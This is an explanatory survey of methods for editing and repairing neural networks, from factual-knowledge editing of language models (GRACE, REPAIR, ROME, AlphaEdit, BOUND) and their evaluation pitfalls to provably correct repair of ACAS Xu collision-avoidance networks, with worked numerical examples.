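A developer can also leave the original weights alone and keep the corrections in a separate store. SERAC, which Mitchell and colleagues published in 2022, checks whether a question falls within the scope of a stored correction. If it does, a second, smaller model answers using that correction. Otherwise the original model answers. Locality therefore depends mostly on the check, because the smaller model answers any question that SERAC wrongly treats as related. Meng and colleagues note that Mitchell and colleagues had demonstrated SERAC on up to 75 edits.

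*Aging with GRACE* (2022) describes GRACE, a method that adds a store of edits to one layer. Each entry has a key, a replacement output and a matching radius. When a question's hidden state at that layer lies within the radius of a stored key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the one stored in that entry. Otherwise the layer works normally.

Suppose the stored key for Darrieux's native language is (1, 1), and three further questions produce these hidden states:

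| Question | Hidden state | Distance from the key | Radius 0.8 | Radius 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close rephrasing | (1.3, 1.4) | 0.5 | English | English |
| A looser rephrasing | (1.5, 2.2) | 1.3 | French | English |
| The native language of another French actor | (1.6, 1.8) | 1.0 | French | English |

The first distance is the square root of 0.3² + 0.4², and the others are calculated the same way. A radius of 0.8 leaves the answer about the other actor unchanged but misses the looser rephrasing. A radius of 1.4 covers both rephrasings but also gives the other actor the wrong language. No radius works for all three questions, because the other actor's question is closer to the key than the looser rephrasing is.

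The radius also affects the size of the store. In one experiment, a small starting radius of 0.1 produced 547 entries, and 60% of the questions held back for testing eventually fell within the radius of some key. With larger starting radii, the store needed fewer entries, and each covered more questions. When a question matched a key, the answer was usually right. An entry is easier to inspect or remove than a change spread through a weight matrix.

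### Scores from 2025 and 2026

*REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of keeping edits in a separate store. An earlier method, WISE, copies one weight matrix, writes the edits into the copy and uses it only for questions that seem related to an edit. REPAIR keeps several such copies and monitors their errors. It deletes the copy that fails most often and trains a new one on the failed edits. It also groups similar edits to reduce conflicts, and later merges the copies.

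Wang and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA-3 with eight billion weights, using zsRE, a set of factual questions and rephrasings of them. Each cell lists reliability, generality and locality, in that order.

| Method | After 1 edit | After 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changing important weights | 96%, 93%, 2% | 69%, 67%, 8% |
| MEND | 95%, 93%, 96% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
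| ROME | 85%, 80%, 99% | 1%, 1%, 1% |
| MEMIT, batch version | 84%, 81%, 99% | 63%, 63%, 62% |
| GRACE | 97%, 36%, 100% | 93%, 8%, 100% |
| WISE | 94%, 92%, 100% | 45%, 44%, 51% |
| REPAIR | 94%, 92%, 100% | 68%, 65%, 89% |

For a single edit, several methods do well on all three tests. After 1,000 edits, REPAIR balances the three best, but it gets about a third of its corrections wrong. GRACE keeps 93% of its corrections and leaves unrelated answers unchanged, but it almost never gives the corrected answer when the question is rephrased. This makes it much like the lookup table of known bad inputs that Sinitsin and colleagues wanted to improve on.

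Fine-tuning matched REPAIR for reliability and generality after 1,000 edits, but its locality was poor from the first edit. Using it to correct one answer changed nearly all the unrelated answers in the test.

REPAIR's locality was lower on another model, Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights, where it scored 72%, 70% and 67% after 1,000 edits. The comparison comes from REPAIR's own developers and leaves out AlphaEdit, for which Fang and colleagues report 94.5% reliability and 91.1% generality after 2,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA3. The two groups' tests differ in ways that affect the scores, so AlphaEdit's much higher figures can't be compared directly with REPAIR's. For MEMIT on the same model and dataset, Fang and colleagues report 34.6% reliability after 2,000 edits, while Wang and colleagues report 63% after 1,000.

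Their locality scores are even less comparable. Fang and colleagues measure the percentage of unrelated questions the edited model answers correctly, which was 32.6% for AlphaEdit and 31.9% before any edit. Wang and colleagues measure the percentage of answers that stayed the same. Accuracy can stay at 32% even if edits make many correct answers wrong, as long as they correct a similar number of wrong ones, so AlphaEdit's score can't show how many correct answers were lost.

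## What happens to a language model after one fact is changed

Most scores for ROME, AlphaEdit and similar editing methods come from short questions worded much like the edit. Researchers have since tested whether edited models can write free-form answers, complete sentences containing "not", draw conclusions from a new fact and handle hundreds of further edits. The methods did much worse on nearly all of these tests, although some of the tests are also flawed.

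### Letting the model write its own answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. They edited each model only on questions it got wrong, so the edits corrected real mistakes, unlike those in CounterFact. They tested six methods, one edit at a time, on three models with seven or eight billion weights. By the scoring used in earlier papers, 95.6% of the edits succeeded, but 38.9% succeeded when the models had to answer as they would for a user.

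Part of the gap comes from teacher forcing. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. With teacher forcing, the scoring program feeds in the correct token at every step, whatever the model chose. Suppose the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and the edited model would answer "Marie Curie". If each name is one token, the program marks "Marie" as wrong and replaces it with "Wilhelm". The model may well continue with "Conrad" and then "Röntgen". If it does, this failed edit scores 67%, because the usual score is the share of matching tokens.

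The usual scoring also cuts the reply to the length of the correct answer, so it ignores anything the model says after that. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model gave the target answer, "April 1st", and then continued, "ends at noon on April 2nd".

Yang and colleagues changed one part of the scoring at a time on 3,000 of the questions, using Llama-3. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

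| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Another model judges the answer right or wrong | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Reply runs to its natural end | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

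Cutting the reply short inflated the scores of fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT more than teacher forcing did. Without the added instructions, teacher forcing made almost no difference to ROME, which scored 98.5% with it and 96.7% without. GRACE instead failed because the added instructions probably moved most questions out of range of its stored keys.

GRACE and WISE lower the overall average. The other four methods corrected about 56% of the real mistakes, which is still unreliable because they failed on more than four in ten. Single edits had few side effects on unrelated questions. In some of the failures, the model gave the correct answer but kept repeating it. A program could trim the repetition, but trimming would not help when the extra text contradicts the answer.

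An edit can fail when the same fact comes up in a different sentence form. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited facts phrased as questions, then had the model complete an ordinary sentence about each fact. It failed to give the new answer about 70% of the time. One edited model gave 1904 as Martha Neumark's date of birth when asked directly, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

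### Editing "is" and asking "is not"

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues argue that most of the reported success of editing is illusory. They tested nine methods of the same kind as ROME, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. With each method, they made 2,000 edits from each of four datasets.

The researchers also wrote a negated version of every fact. In the example about the actress Danielle Darrieux, the edit taught the model to write "English" after either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" or the same words followed by "not". They then had the model complete one of the two sentences and counted how often it wrote exactly "English". A high score is good if the edit and the test used the same sentence, and bad if only one of them contained "not". These are the results for AlphaEdit on Llama-3.

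| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 96.0% | 83.0% |
| zsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 93.6% | 86.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 89.8% | 73.2% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 64.2% | 36.2% |

On the first three datasets, the edited model usually wrote "English" whether or not the sentence contained "not". The other eight methods gave similar results on Llama-3. On Wiki-Counterfact, however, all nine gave the inserted answer to fewer than 9% of the negated questions after an ordinary edit, which is roughly what a developer would want. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that every method fails on every dataset. They point out that the methods also made fewer successful edits on Wiki-Counterfact, and take this as a sign that forcing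 an answer conflicts with respecting its meaning.

The experiment also lacks a control, because the researchers don't report how the unedited models completed the negated sentences. The name "Darrieux" comes before both "is" and "is not", and attention draws only on earlier tokens, so the edited layer receives the same key at the name in both sentences and produces the same output. Only later processing can take account of "not". The same is true in an unedited model, so it might also complete "is not" with "French". Each model also had 2,000 edits, so some failures could come from accumulated damage rather than from changing one fact.

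In another test, the researchers turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true or false. AlphaEdit's score on Multi-CounterFact dropped from 95.6% to 76.5% on Llama-3, and from 86.0% to 31.2% on Qwen2.5. These models could often produce the new answer yet fail to label the statement containing it as true.

There were exceptions here too. On Wiki-Counterfact, AlphaEdit's score on Llama-3 hardly changed, at 65.8% compared with 65.4%. On MQuAKE, Qwen2.5's score with a method called EMMET rose from 38.2% to 74.1%. The correct reply was always "true", so a model that had started agreeing with everything would have done well.

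### Whether the smallest change finds a shortcut

Liu and colleagues explain these failures by comparing editing with adversarial attacks on image classifiers. Both involve finding a small change that produces a chosen output, although editing changes the weights instead of the input. Attacks succeed through changes that mean nothing to a person, so the researchers infer that editing will also tend to exploit meaningless shortcuts.

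Part of this argument is sound. Suppose an edit only has to make "English" likely after "is". The smallest change that achieves this can't be larger than the smallest change that also gives a sensible answer after "is not", because an added requirement can only rule out solutions. The procedure therefore doesn't guarantee the right answer to the negated question.

The smallest change need not be a shortcut. The later layers of a language model already process statements about thousands of native English speakers. If the edit makes Darrieux's internal representation resemble theirs, those layers might handle "not" as well for her as for anyone else. A small change can generalise, as Santurkar and colleagues' edit for vehicles in snow did.

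The researchers also call the conflict intrinsic to this way of editing. That seems too strong, because a developer could include negated sentences among the requirements and penalise the inserted answer in those sentences. But this would fix only the kinds of question the developer thought to include.

### Other facts that should change

A new fact often implies others. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a test of these consequences. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe, and the edited model then answers six kinds of question.

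| Kind of question | What the edited model should answer |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is Carminowe's sibling |
| Composition through the new fact | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Composition through another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Carminowe |
| Another name for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson's siblings include Carminowe |
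| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions for which the model already had the necessary knowledge. The editing methods' average accuracy was still only 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the kind of edit. They scored at least 86.8% in every setting when the question used another name for the subject. ROME on GPT-2 XL scored only 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on the two kinds of composition.

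ROME also preserved only 37.6% of the other facts about the edited subject, such as who Prince's mother is. The usual locality tests use questions about other subjects, so they miss this damage.

With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalisation fell from 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects to 5.5% for popular ones. Popular subjects have more facts attached to them, so an edit may contradict more of what the model has learned.

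The best results came from putting the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. Before each question, the researchers added a sentence that began with "Imagine that" and stated the new fact. On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA. When this method failed on LLaMA, the model declined to answer in 71% of the cases examined. Wrong or unrelated answers made up 18% of the failures with the added sentence, compared with 34.5% with ROME.

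This is good evidence for keeping corrections outside the weights, but the test always supplied the right correction, whereas a system with thousands of stored corrections would first have to find it. The averages also cover different sets of edits, because each method counts only the edits that took hold. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns about this problem after applying RippleEdits to newer models, where between 18 and 99 of 100 edits took hold.

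### Deciding what else should change

RippleEdits tests consequences that follow by definition, such as that if one person is another's sibling, the second is also the first's sibling. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that many consequences are much less clear. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, either man might have changed nationality, or both might come from a third country. If it learns that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate, the probability that the animal is venomous should change, but even experts may disagree about how much.

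The researchers relate this to belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how a rational person should fit new information into existing beliefs. The right conclusion depends on what else the person believes. An evaluator who doesn't know a model's other beliefs may therefore be unable to tell a reasonable inference from an error.

To get definite answers, Hase and colleagues created an artificial world in which a person's place of education affects the likely occupation. A statistical model calculated how the probabilities should change after each edit. For a downstream fact such as occupation, the rule is

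probability of occupation = sum over schools of (probability of school × probability of occupation given school)

Suppose 60% of school A's graduates are film producers and 10% are politicians, while for school B the figures are 10% and 70%. If there is a 95% chance that someone attended A and a 5% chance that they attended B, the probability that they are a producer is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 57.5%, and the probability that they are a politician is 13%. If new evidence reverses the two schools' chances, these probabilities become 12.5% and 67%. The best guess should then change from producer to politician, even though the new evidence is only about the school.

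The researchers trained a small language model, with 83 million weights, on text about this world, then edited it by fine-tuning a few small added matrices. The model named the new school after every edit, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when an edit should also have changed the best guess about a related fact, the model got that fact right only 1% of the time.

The result is clear but may not apply to larger models. The small model had not learned what words like "not" meant even before the edits. One test measured how far its probabilities for a statement and its negation were from adding up to one, and the average error was 0.22 before editing and 0.23 afterwards. The missing control in the test with Danielle Darrieux matters because a model can make such errors before it is edited.

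Hase and colleagues still defend editing as necessary, because developers need some way to control particular beliefs in a model and keep it up to date. They also discuss a critique by Pinter and Elhadad, who prefer to update a collection of documents that the model retrieves from. Documents are easier to correct, but the old fact may remain in the model's weights and conflict with them.

### From one edit to thousands

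Gupta and colleagues repeatedly edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and measured whether the models kept earlier edits and could still perform ordinary language tasks. At first, the models slowly lost earlier edits and some of their general ability. Then they suddenly lost almost everything, including the ability to take new edits.

With ROME, the sudden collapse began after 100 to 1,000 edits, and a single edit in the series often caused it. Applying one of these "disabling edits" to a fresh copy of the model ruined that copy too, so changing one fact can destroy a model even when the edit itself succeeds. Disabling edits changed the weights about 400 times as much as normal ones.

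GPT-J lasted longer under MEMIT, collapsing after about 1,400 edits, and no single MEMIT edit disabled a previously unedited model. This may be because MEMIT spreads each change over several layers.

Part of ROME's problem came from its original code, which handled keys inconsistently, so Yang and colleagues used a corrected version. Even with that version, only about 0.1% of ROME's corrections held after 1,000 successive edits when the models wrote their own answers. Fine-tuning retained 40.5%, far more than any of the other five methods, but it scored at most 20.4% for locality, which measures whether unrelated answers stay the same. GRACE left unrelated answers intact, but only about 2% of its corrections worked.

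MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, because later batches overwrote earlier ones. But no method the researchers tried in batches reached 30% on Llama-3, so collecting corrections and making them together was only a partial remedy.

Edits made with newer methods last longer. Liu and colleagues gave all nine methods a feature of AlphaEdit that protects earlier edits. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3, MEMIT with this feature made the new answer more probable than the old one in 99.6% of cases on Multi-CounterFact. Fang and colleagues had reported 65.7% for ordinary MEMIT in a similar test. Much of AlphaEdit's advantage may therefore come from this feature, which other methods can adopt.

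AlphaEdit's advantage weakens after about 5,000 edits, so serious decline now seems to begin after several thousand edits, up from somewhere between 100 and 1,400. That conclusion is tentative because the models and tests differ, and because Liu and colleagues measured only the edited facts, which a model can retain while losing other abilities.

Methods that keep edits in a separate store can fail differently. Wang and colleagues, who developed REPAIR, give an example from an earlier method of this kind. After an edit about the launch of an athletics competition in 2006, the model answered "2006" when asked for the release date of a television season.

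### Where a fact is and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that causal tracing, which ROME used to locate stored facts, gave no useful guidance about which layer to edit. Changing a layer other than the one that tracing pointed to could also replace the fact. This casts doubt on the idea that a developer can use tracing to find where a mistake is stored and correct it there.

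This finding makes sense if many layers influence the answer. Tracing shows where restoring information brings back the old answer, but an edit needs a place where a change can produce the new one. The finding casts more doubt on the explanation for why ROME works than on ROME's scores, because developers can try several layers and keep the best.

Choosing where to edit the model can still help if the choice is based on which parts affect the output, as in a study of a more practical mistake.

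### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers often build on packages, which are collections of code that other people have published. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under one of these invented names and wait for a programmer or an automated coding tool to install it.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, tried to stop three models with seven or eight billion weights from inventing package names. They chose requests for Python packages on which a model had invented a name in at least three of five tries, so the error rates in the study are much higher than a typical user would see.

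Their method, BOUND, first measures which weight matrices most affect the model's preference for invented names over real ones. It attaches small trainable matrices to the top five and leaves the original weights fixed. Training on 50 requests then minimises

loss = 1.0 × (loss on real names) + 0.15 × (penalty for invented names) + 0.03 × (change in outputs on related prompts)

The table shows averages over the three models. A real package is one that exists, whether or not it suits the task.

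| Method | Invented name, edited requests | Invented name, new requests | At least one real package, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 85.0% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| BOUND | 20.5% | 31.1% | 82.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 23.8% | 45.8% | 78.9% |
| MEMIT | 77.8% | 77.4% | 80.6% |
| ROME | 23.9% | 31.8% | 22.0% |

On new requests, ROME reduced the number of invented names about as much as BOUND did, but the last column shows that it did so largely by stopping the models from naming packages at all. MEMIT kept the real packages but corrected few of the invented ones. ROME and MEMIT were both designed to attach a new answer to a named subject, and a request for suitable packages has no such subject.

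BOUND's improvement carried over to new requests but was smaller on other tasks. The share of answers with an invented name fell from 49.7% to 32.0% when the models wrote installation commands, but only from 35.0% to 32.4% when they wrote complete programs. The side effects on a standard programming test were small, with the share of problems solved on the first attempt falling by about 1.4 percentage points for two of the models and rising by 0.6 points for the third. The researchers did not test general knowledge or reasoning outside programming.

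Choosing the matrices at random instead of using BOUND's selection raised the share of recommended names that were invented from 15.1% to 21.5%. Removing terms from the loss had a much larger effect. The share rose to 56.5% without the penalty for invented names and to 56.4% without the term that limits changes on related prompts.

BOUND's developers call it model editing, but it is also a form of fine-tuning. The ordinary fine-tuning it was compared with used only the real names and did not penalize invented ones. The study is therefore weak evidence that editing beats retraining. It does show that carefully designed retraining can correct many real mistakes, including on new requests, and that a simpler version does less well.

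A separate program could correct the model's answers instead of changing its weights, because a public index lists the packages that exist. In one comparison, a program checked the unedited models' answers, listed the invalid names and requested new answers, for up to five rounds. About 60% of the final answers to the edited requests still contained an invented name. A simpler program could delete every name missing from the index. It would also have to check when each package first appeared, since an attacker may already have registered an invented name.

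Deleting the invented names would stop them from reaching the user, but it would leave about a fifth of the unedited models' answers to new requests empty, because those answers contained no real package. In a complete program, deleting an invented name would also leave the code that depends on that package broken.

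## Repairs with a mathematical guarantee in an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Researchers usually test an edited language model on a sample of questions, so the edit may still fail on others. For some small networks, they can instead write a requirement that covers every input in a range and calculate new weights that provably meet it. This is called provable repair. Several of its methods were first tried on networks that compute collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft.

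### ACAS Xu and its safety properties

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice originally came from a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). A prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that need less than three megabytes in total.

Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A separate network handles each combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

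Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can cover every distance, angle and speed. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten safety properties as formulas and tried to prove that the networks satisfied them. Property 5, for example, requires the network to advise "strong right" when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. This property and most of the others held, but some checks ran out of time.

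Property 8 failed for the single network it covers, which is used when the previous advisory was "weak left" and vertical separation is large. If the other aircraft is behind and to the right on nearly the same heading, this network should repeat "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues found an input for which it did neither and also contradicted the lookup table. They wrote that retraining would address the problem. They proved that the network violated a rule, but they did not compare it with pilots, who might make the same error.

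### How a verifier finds a violating input

The ACAS Xu networks use rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero. Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, between 0 and 4, and two such units:

- first unit = max(0, x)
- second unit = max(0, x − 1)
- output = first unit − 2 × second unit

The output must never fall below 0. A verifier searches for a violation by checking the cases where each unit is on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero). The first unit passes x through over the whole range, so only the second needs to be split into cases. If the second is off, x is at most 1 and the output is x, which is never negative. If the second is on, the output is x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which is negative whenever x is above 2. The verifier can return x = 2.5, where the output is −0.5. If neither case had contained a violation, the search would have proved that the requirement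 holds.

Each of the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network can be on or off, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, avoids trying most of them. It temporarily lets a unit's output be inconsistent with its input and corrects these mismatches as it searches. It considers a unit's on and off cases separately only after correcting that unit five times. The search that found the violation of property 8 still took about 11 hours. Reluplex also rounds its arithmetic for speed, so its proofs are not strictly guaranteed to be correct. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks.

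### Linear regions and the difficulty of repair

The tiny network's output follows one straight line for inputs between 0 and 1 and another for inputs between 1 and 4. Larger networks of rectified linear units behave similarly. As long as no unit switches on or off, each layer only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results, so the whole network is linear. A set of inputs that switch on the same units is called a linear region.

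Changing a weight can change both the line within a region and the region's boundaries. Let w be the weight on x in the second unit, currently 1. At x = 2.5, the output is

2.5 − 2 × max(0, 2.5w − 1)

Lowering w raises the output steadily until w reaches 0.4, where the unit switches off and lowering w further has no effect. With many units and many inputs to correct, a solver may have to consider a huge number of such switches. Even repairing a single layer is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

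### Repair as a linear program

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, use two copies of the network so that changing weights doesn't switch units on or off. The activation copy keeps the old weights and determines which units are on. The value copy calculates the output using that pattern, even if its own units would have switched differently. The copies start out identical, so the output is initially unchanged. The repair then changes one layer of the value copy. Because the pattern of on and off units stays fixed for any given input, the output for that input depends linearly on those changes.

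Suppose the developer requires an output of at least 0 at x = 2.5. Let a and b be the changes to the weights on x in the first and second units. Both units are on, so

new output = 2.5(1 + a) − 2 × (2.5(1 + b) − 1) = −0.5 + 2.5a − 5b

The requirement is now −0.5 + 2.5a − 5b ≥ 0. Finding the smallest total change that satisfies it is a linear program (a problem with a linear goal and linear constraints), which standard software solves efficiently. Changing b has twice the effect of changing a, so the smallest change is a = 0 and b = −0.1.

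For a larger network, the program is

minimise the size of Δ, subject to A(N(x) + JΔ) ≤ c for every listed x

Here Δ is the list of weight changes, N(x) is the old output, and J contains the effect of each weight on each output for input x. A and c express the requirement, for example that the score for "squirrel" must be higher than every other score. If the program has no solution, no change to that layer of the value copy can meet the requirement.

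The repair at x = 2.5 does not fix x = 3, where the output is still −0.4. A straight line stays at or above 0 if both of its ends do, so the developer can cover the whole range from 0 to 4 by repairing only the ends of each linear region, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points. The key point that needs the largest change is x = 4, where the new output is −2 + 4a − 8b. The smallest sufficient change is b = −0.25, which guarantees that the output is at or above 0 for every x in the range.

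### Results against fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the ACAS Xu network that violates property 8. They could not compute its linear regions across all five inputs, so they chose ten flat, two-dimensional slices of the input space that contained violations. The property allows either of two advisories, but a linear program can't express that choice, so they required a particular advisory at each key point.

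They also repaired a handwritten-digit classifier that failed on foggy images, requiring it to give the right answer for every image on the line from a clear picture to its foggy version. Their third network was SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, which they corrected on 752 photographs from the hard collection that Sinitsin and colleagues had used.

| Network | Method | Listed cases corrected | Accuracy lost elsewhere | Accuracy gained on similar failures | Time |
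|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Provable repair | All 10 slices | 0 points | 94.7 points | 21 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | Fine-tuning | Not all sampled points | 11.9 points | 96.0 points | Stopped after 78 minutes |
| Digits | Provable repair, second layer | All 100 lines | 2.4 points | 42.9 points | 11 minutes |
| Digits | Fine-tuning, better setting | All sampled points | 3.2 points | 60.0 points | 1.6 seconds |
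| Digits | Fine-tuning, worse setting | All sampled points | 31.4 points | 37.7 points | 3.1 seconds |
| SqueezeNet | Provable repair, best layer | All 752 pictures | 5.3 points | Not tested | 8 minutes |
| SqueezeNet | Fine-tuning, better setting | All 752 pictures | 13.4 points | Not tested | 153 minutes |

On ACAS Xu, fine-tuning introduced errors on 650 of 5,466 inputs that the network had handled correctly, while provable repair introduced none. But its guarantee covered only the ten slices. Provable repair left 290 of 5,466 violations outside those slices uncorrected, while fine-tuning left 216.

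A gentler form of fine-tuning, which changed one layer, penalised large changes and stopped early, did better in some ways. Applied to either of the last two layers, it corrected all 5,466 outside violations and lost less than 1% of the correct answers. However, it got between 10 and 50 of the sampled repair points wrong, whereas the original network got only three wrong.

The digit results also depend on how the developer fine-tunes. With the better setting and 100 lines, fine-tuning generalised more than provable repair and lost only slightly more accuracy on clear digits. With ten lines, provable repair did better on both measures. Provable repair's advantage over fine-tuning was clearest with few examples, as it was for Santurkar and colleagues' edit for vehicles in snow.

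The eight minutes for SqueezeNet cover only one of the ten layers that Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to repair. They reported the layer where the repair lost the least accuracy. Trying all ten in sequence took more than four hours, and for two of the layers, the solver proved that no repair existed.

### REASSURE: a patch for one region

A repair that changes a network's weights as little as possible may still change its behaviour more than necessary. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) gives the example of an earlier method that minimised changes to a digit classifier's output layer. Changing the classifier's answer for one picture cut its accuracy from 96.8% to 87.5%, and changing the answers for 25 pictures cut it to 6.7%.

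They also object that Sotoudeh and Thakur's repairs can make the output jump at the edge of a region. In the tiny network, the repair for the whole range makes the output jump from 1 to 1.5 at x = 1.

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network. It first finds the linear region that contains the faulty input. A linear program then finds a function p(x) that, added to the old output, meets the requirement throughout that region with the smallest possible maximum change. A support network, g(x), equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 across a narrow strip outside it. The patch combines them:

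patch = max(0, p + Kg − K) − max(0, −p + Kg − K)

K is at least the largest absolute value of p. Inside the region, g = 1 and the patch equals p. Beyond the strip, g = 0, so both terms are zero and the output doesn't change.

In the tiny network, the faulty region runs from 1 to 4. The output at 4 has to rise by 2, and one suitable function is p = 2(x − 1)/3.

| x | Original output | Repair of x = 2.5 only | Repair of the whole range | REASSURE |
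|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −2 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |

All three repairs leave the output at x = 0.5 unchanged, but the two that change weights do so only because the second unit is off at that input. In a larger network, changing a weight can affect many distant regions. Fu and Li prove that REASSURE avoids this if the support network falls off steeply enough. Regions that don't touch the patched one then keep exactly the same outputs, and neighbouring regions that already met the requirement still meet it.

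The guarantee covers only the stated requirement, so a repair can break other correct behaviour inside the patched region. If the requirement assigns one label to the whole region, the repaired network will mislabel any picture there that should have a different label. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) found that REASSURE significantly worsened a network's performance inside the regions it repaired.

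On a simplified collision-avoidance network, REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty regions in about 2.5 seconds and lowered accuracy only from 97.9% to 97.8%. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method also repaired them all, but accuracy fell to 85.6%. REASSURE's patches added an average of 66 weights per region, or about 5,700 in total, to a network that originally had around 3,000.

Such a local repair may not generalise much. Fu and Li used REASSURE to correct 100 of a digit classifier's errors on a test set of 10,000 pictures. Accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%, the gain expected from correcting those 100 pictures alone. Retraining on the original data plus the same errors also reached 99.0%. When they corrected 20 or 50 errors, retraining did slightly better than REASSURE, presumably because it also fixed some other errors. Fine-tuning without the original data lowered accuracy to 81.9%. These results are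 good evidence that retraining can work well when the developer still has the original data, though retraining offers no guarantee about what else will change.

### Writing the requirement

These methods need a requirement written as a formula. That is practical for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A network that reads X-rays or steers a car from camera images takes pixels as input, and nobody knows how to write a formula for all the pixel values that show a displaced fracture or a stopped school bus. A developer can list particular pictures or simple variations on them, such as added fog, but the guarantee then covers only those pictures and variations, not a new patient's X-ray.

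A formula can also fail to capture what its writers want. Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the 36 networks they tested violated it. The violations occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the other aircraft is far away, which later turned out to be acceptable. A provable repair would therefore have enforced an unnecessary rule.

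The computation needed to cover a whole range of inputs grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Sotoudeh and Thakur expect the number of linear regions to grow roughly as the number of units raised to the power of the number of dimensions. For 300 units, that would give about 90,000 regions on a two-dimensional slice and 2.4 trillion across all five inputs.

### Repairing larger networks

Methods for larger networks usually limit which weights can change or which inputs the guarantee covers. Fu and Li patched a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million weights, by starting the patch at a late layer. The patched network was still guaranteed to classify the listed pictures correctly, but the patch's effect on the original images was no longer guaranteed to be local.

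*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that repairs a network without adding a second copy or a patch. The method adds constraints that keep each unit's on or off state fixed for the inputs being repaired, which makes the problem linear. Any solution is a valid repair, but the constraints may rule out others that would work. The paper reports repairs to large image networks, including VGG19, which has about 144 million weights.

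Transformers, the design behind current language models, are harder to repair with a guarantee. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) presents a method that guarantees the right label for every picture on a given list. According to *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), that method stays practical by changing only the final layer. Ishimoto and colleagues instead searched for better weights inside a Vision Transformer with 12 blocks of layers. Their method corrected 74.7% of the targeted mistakes on average but gives no guarantee.

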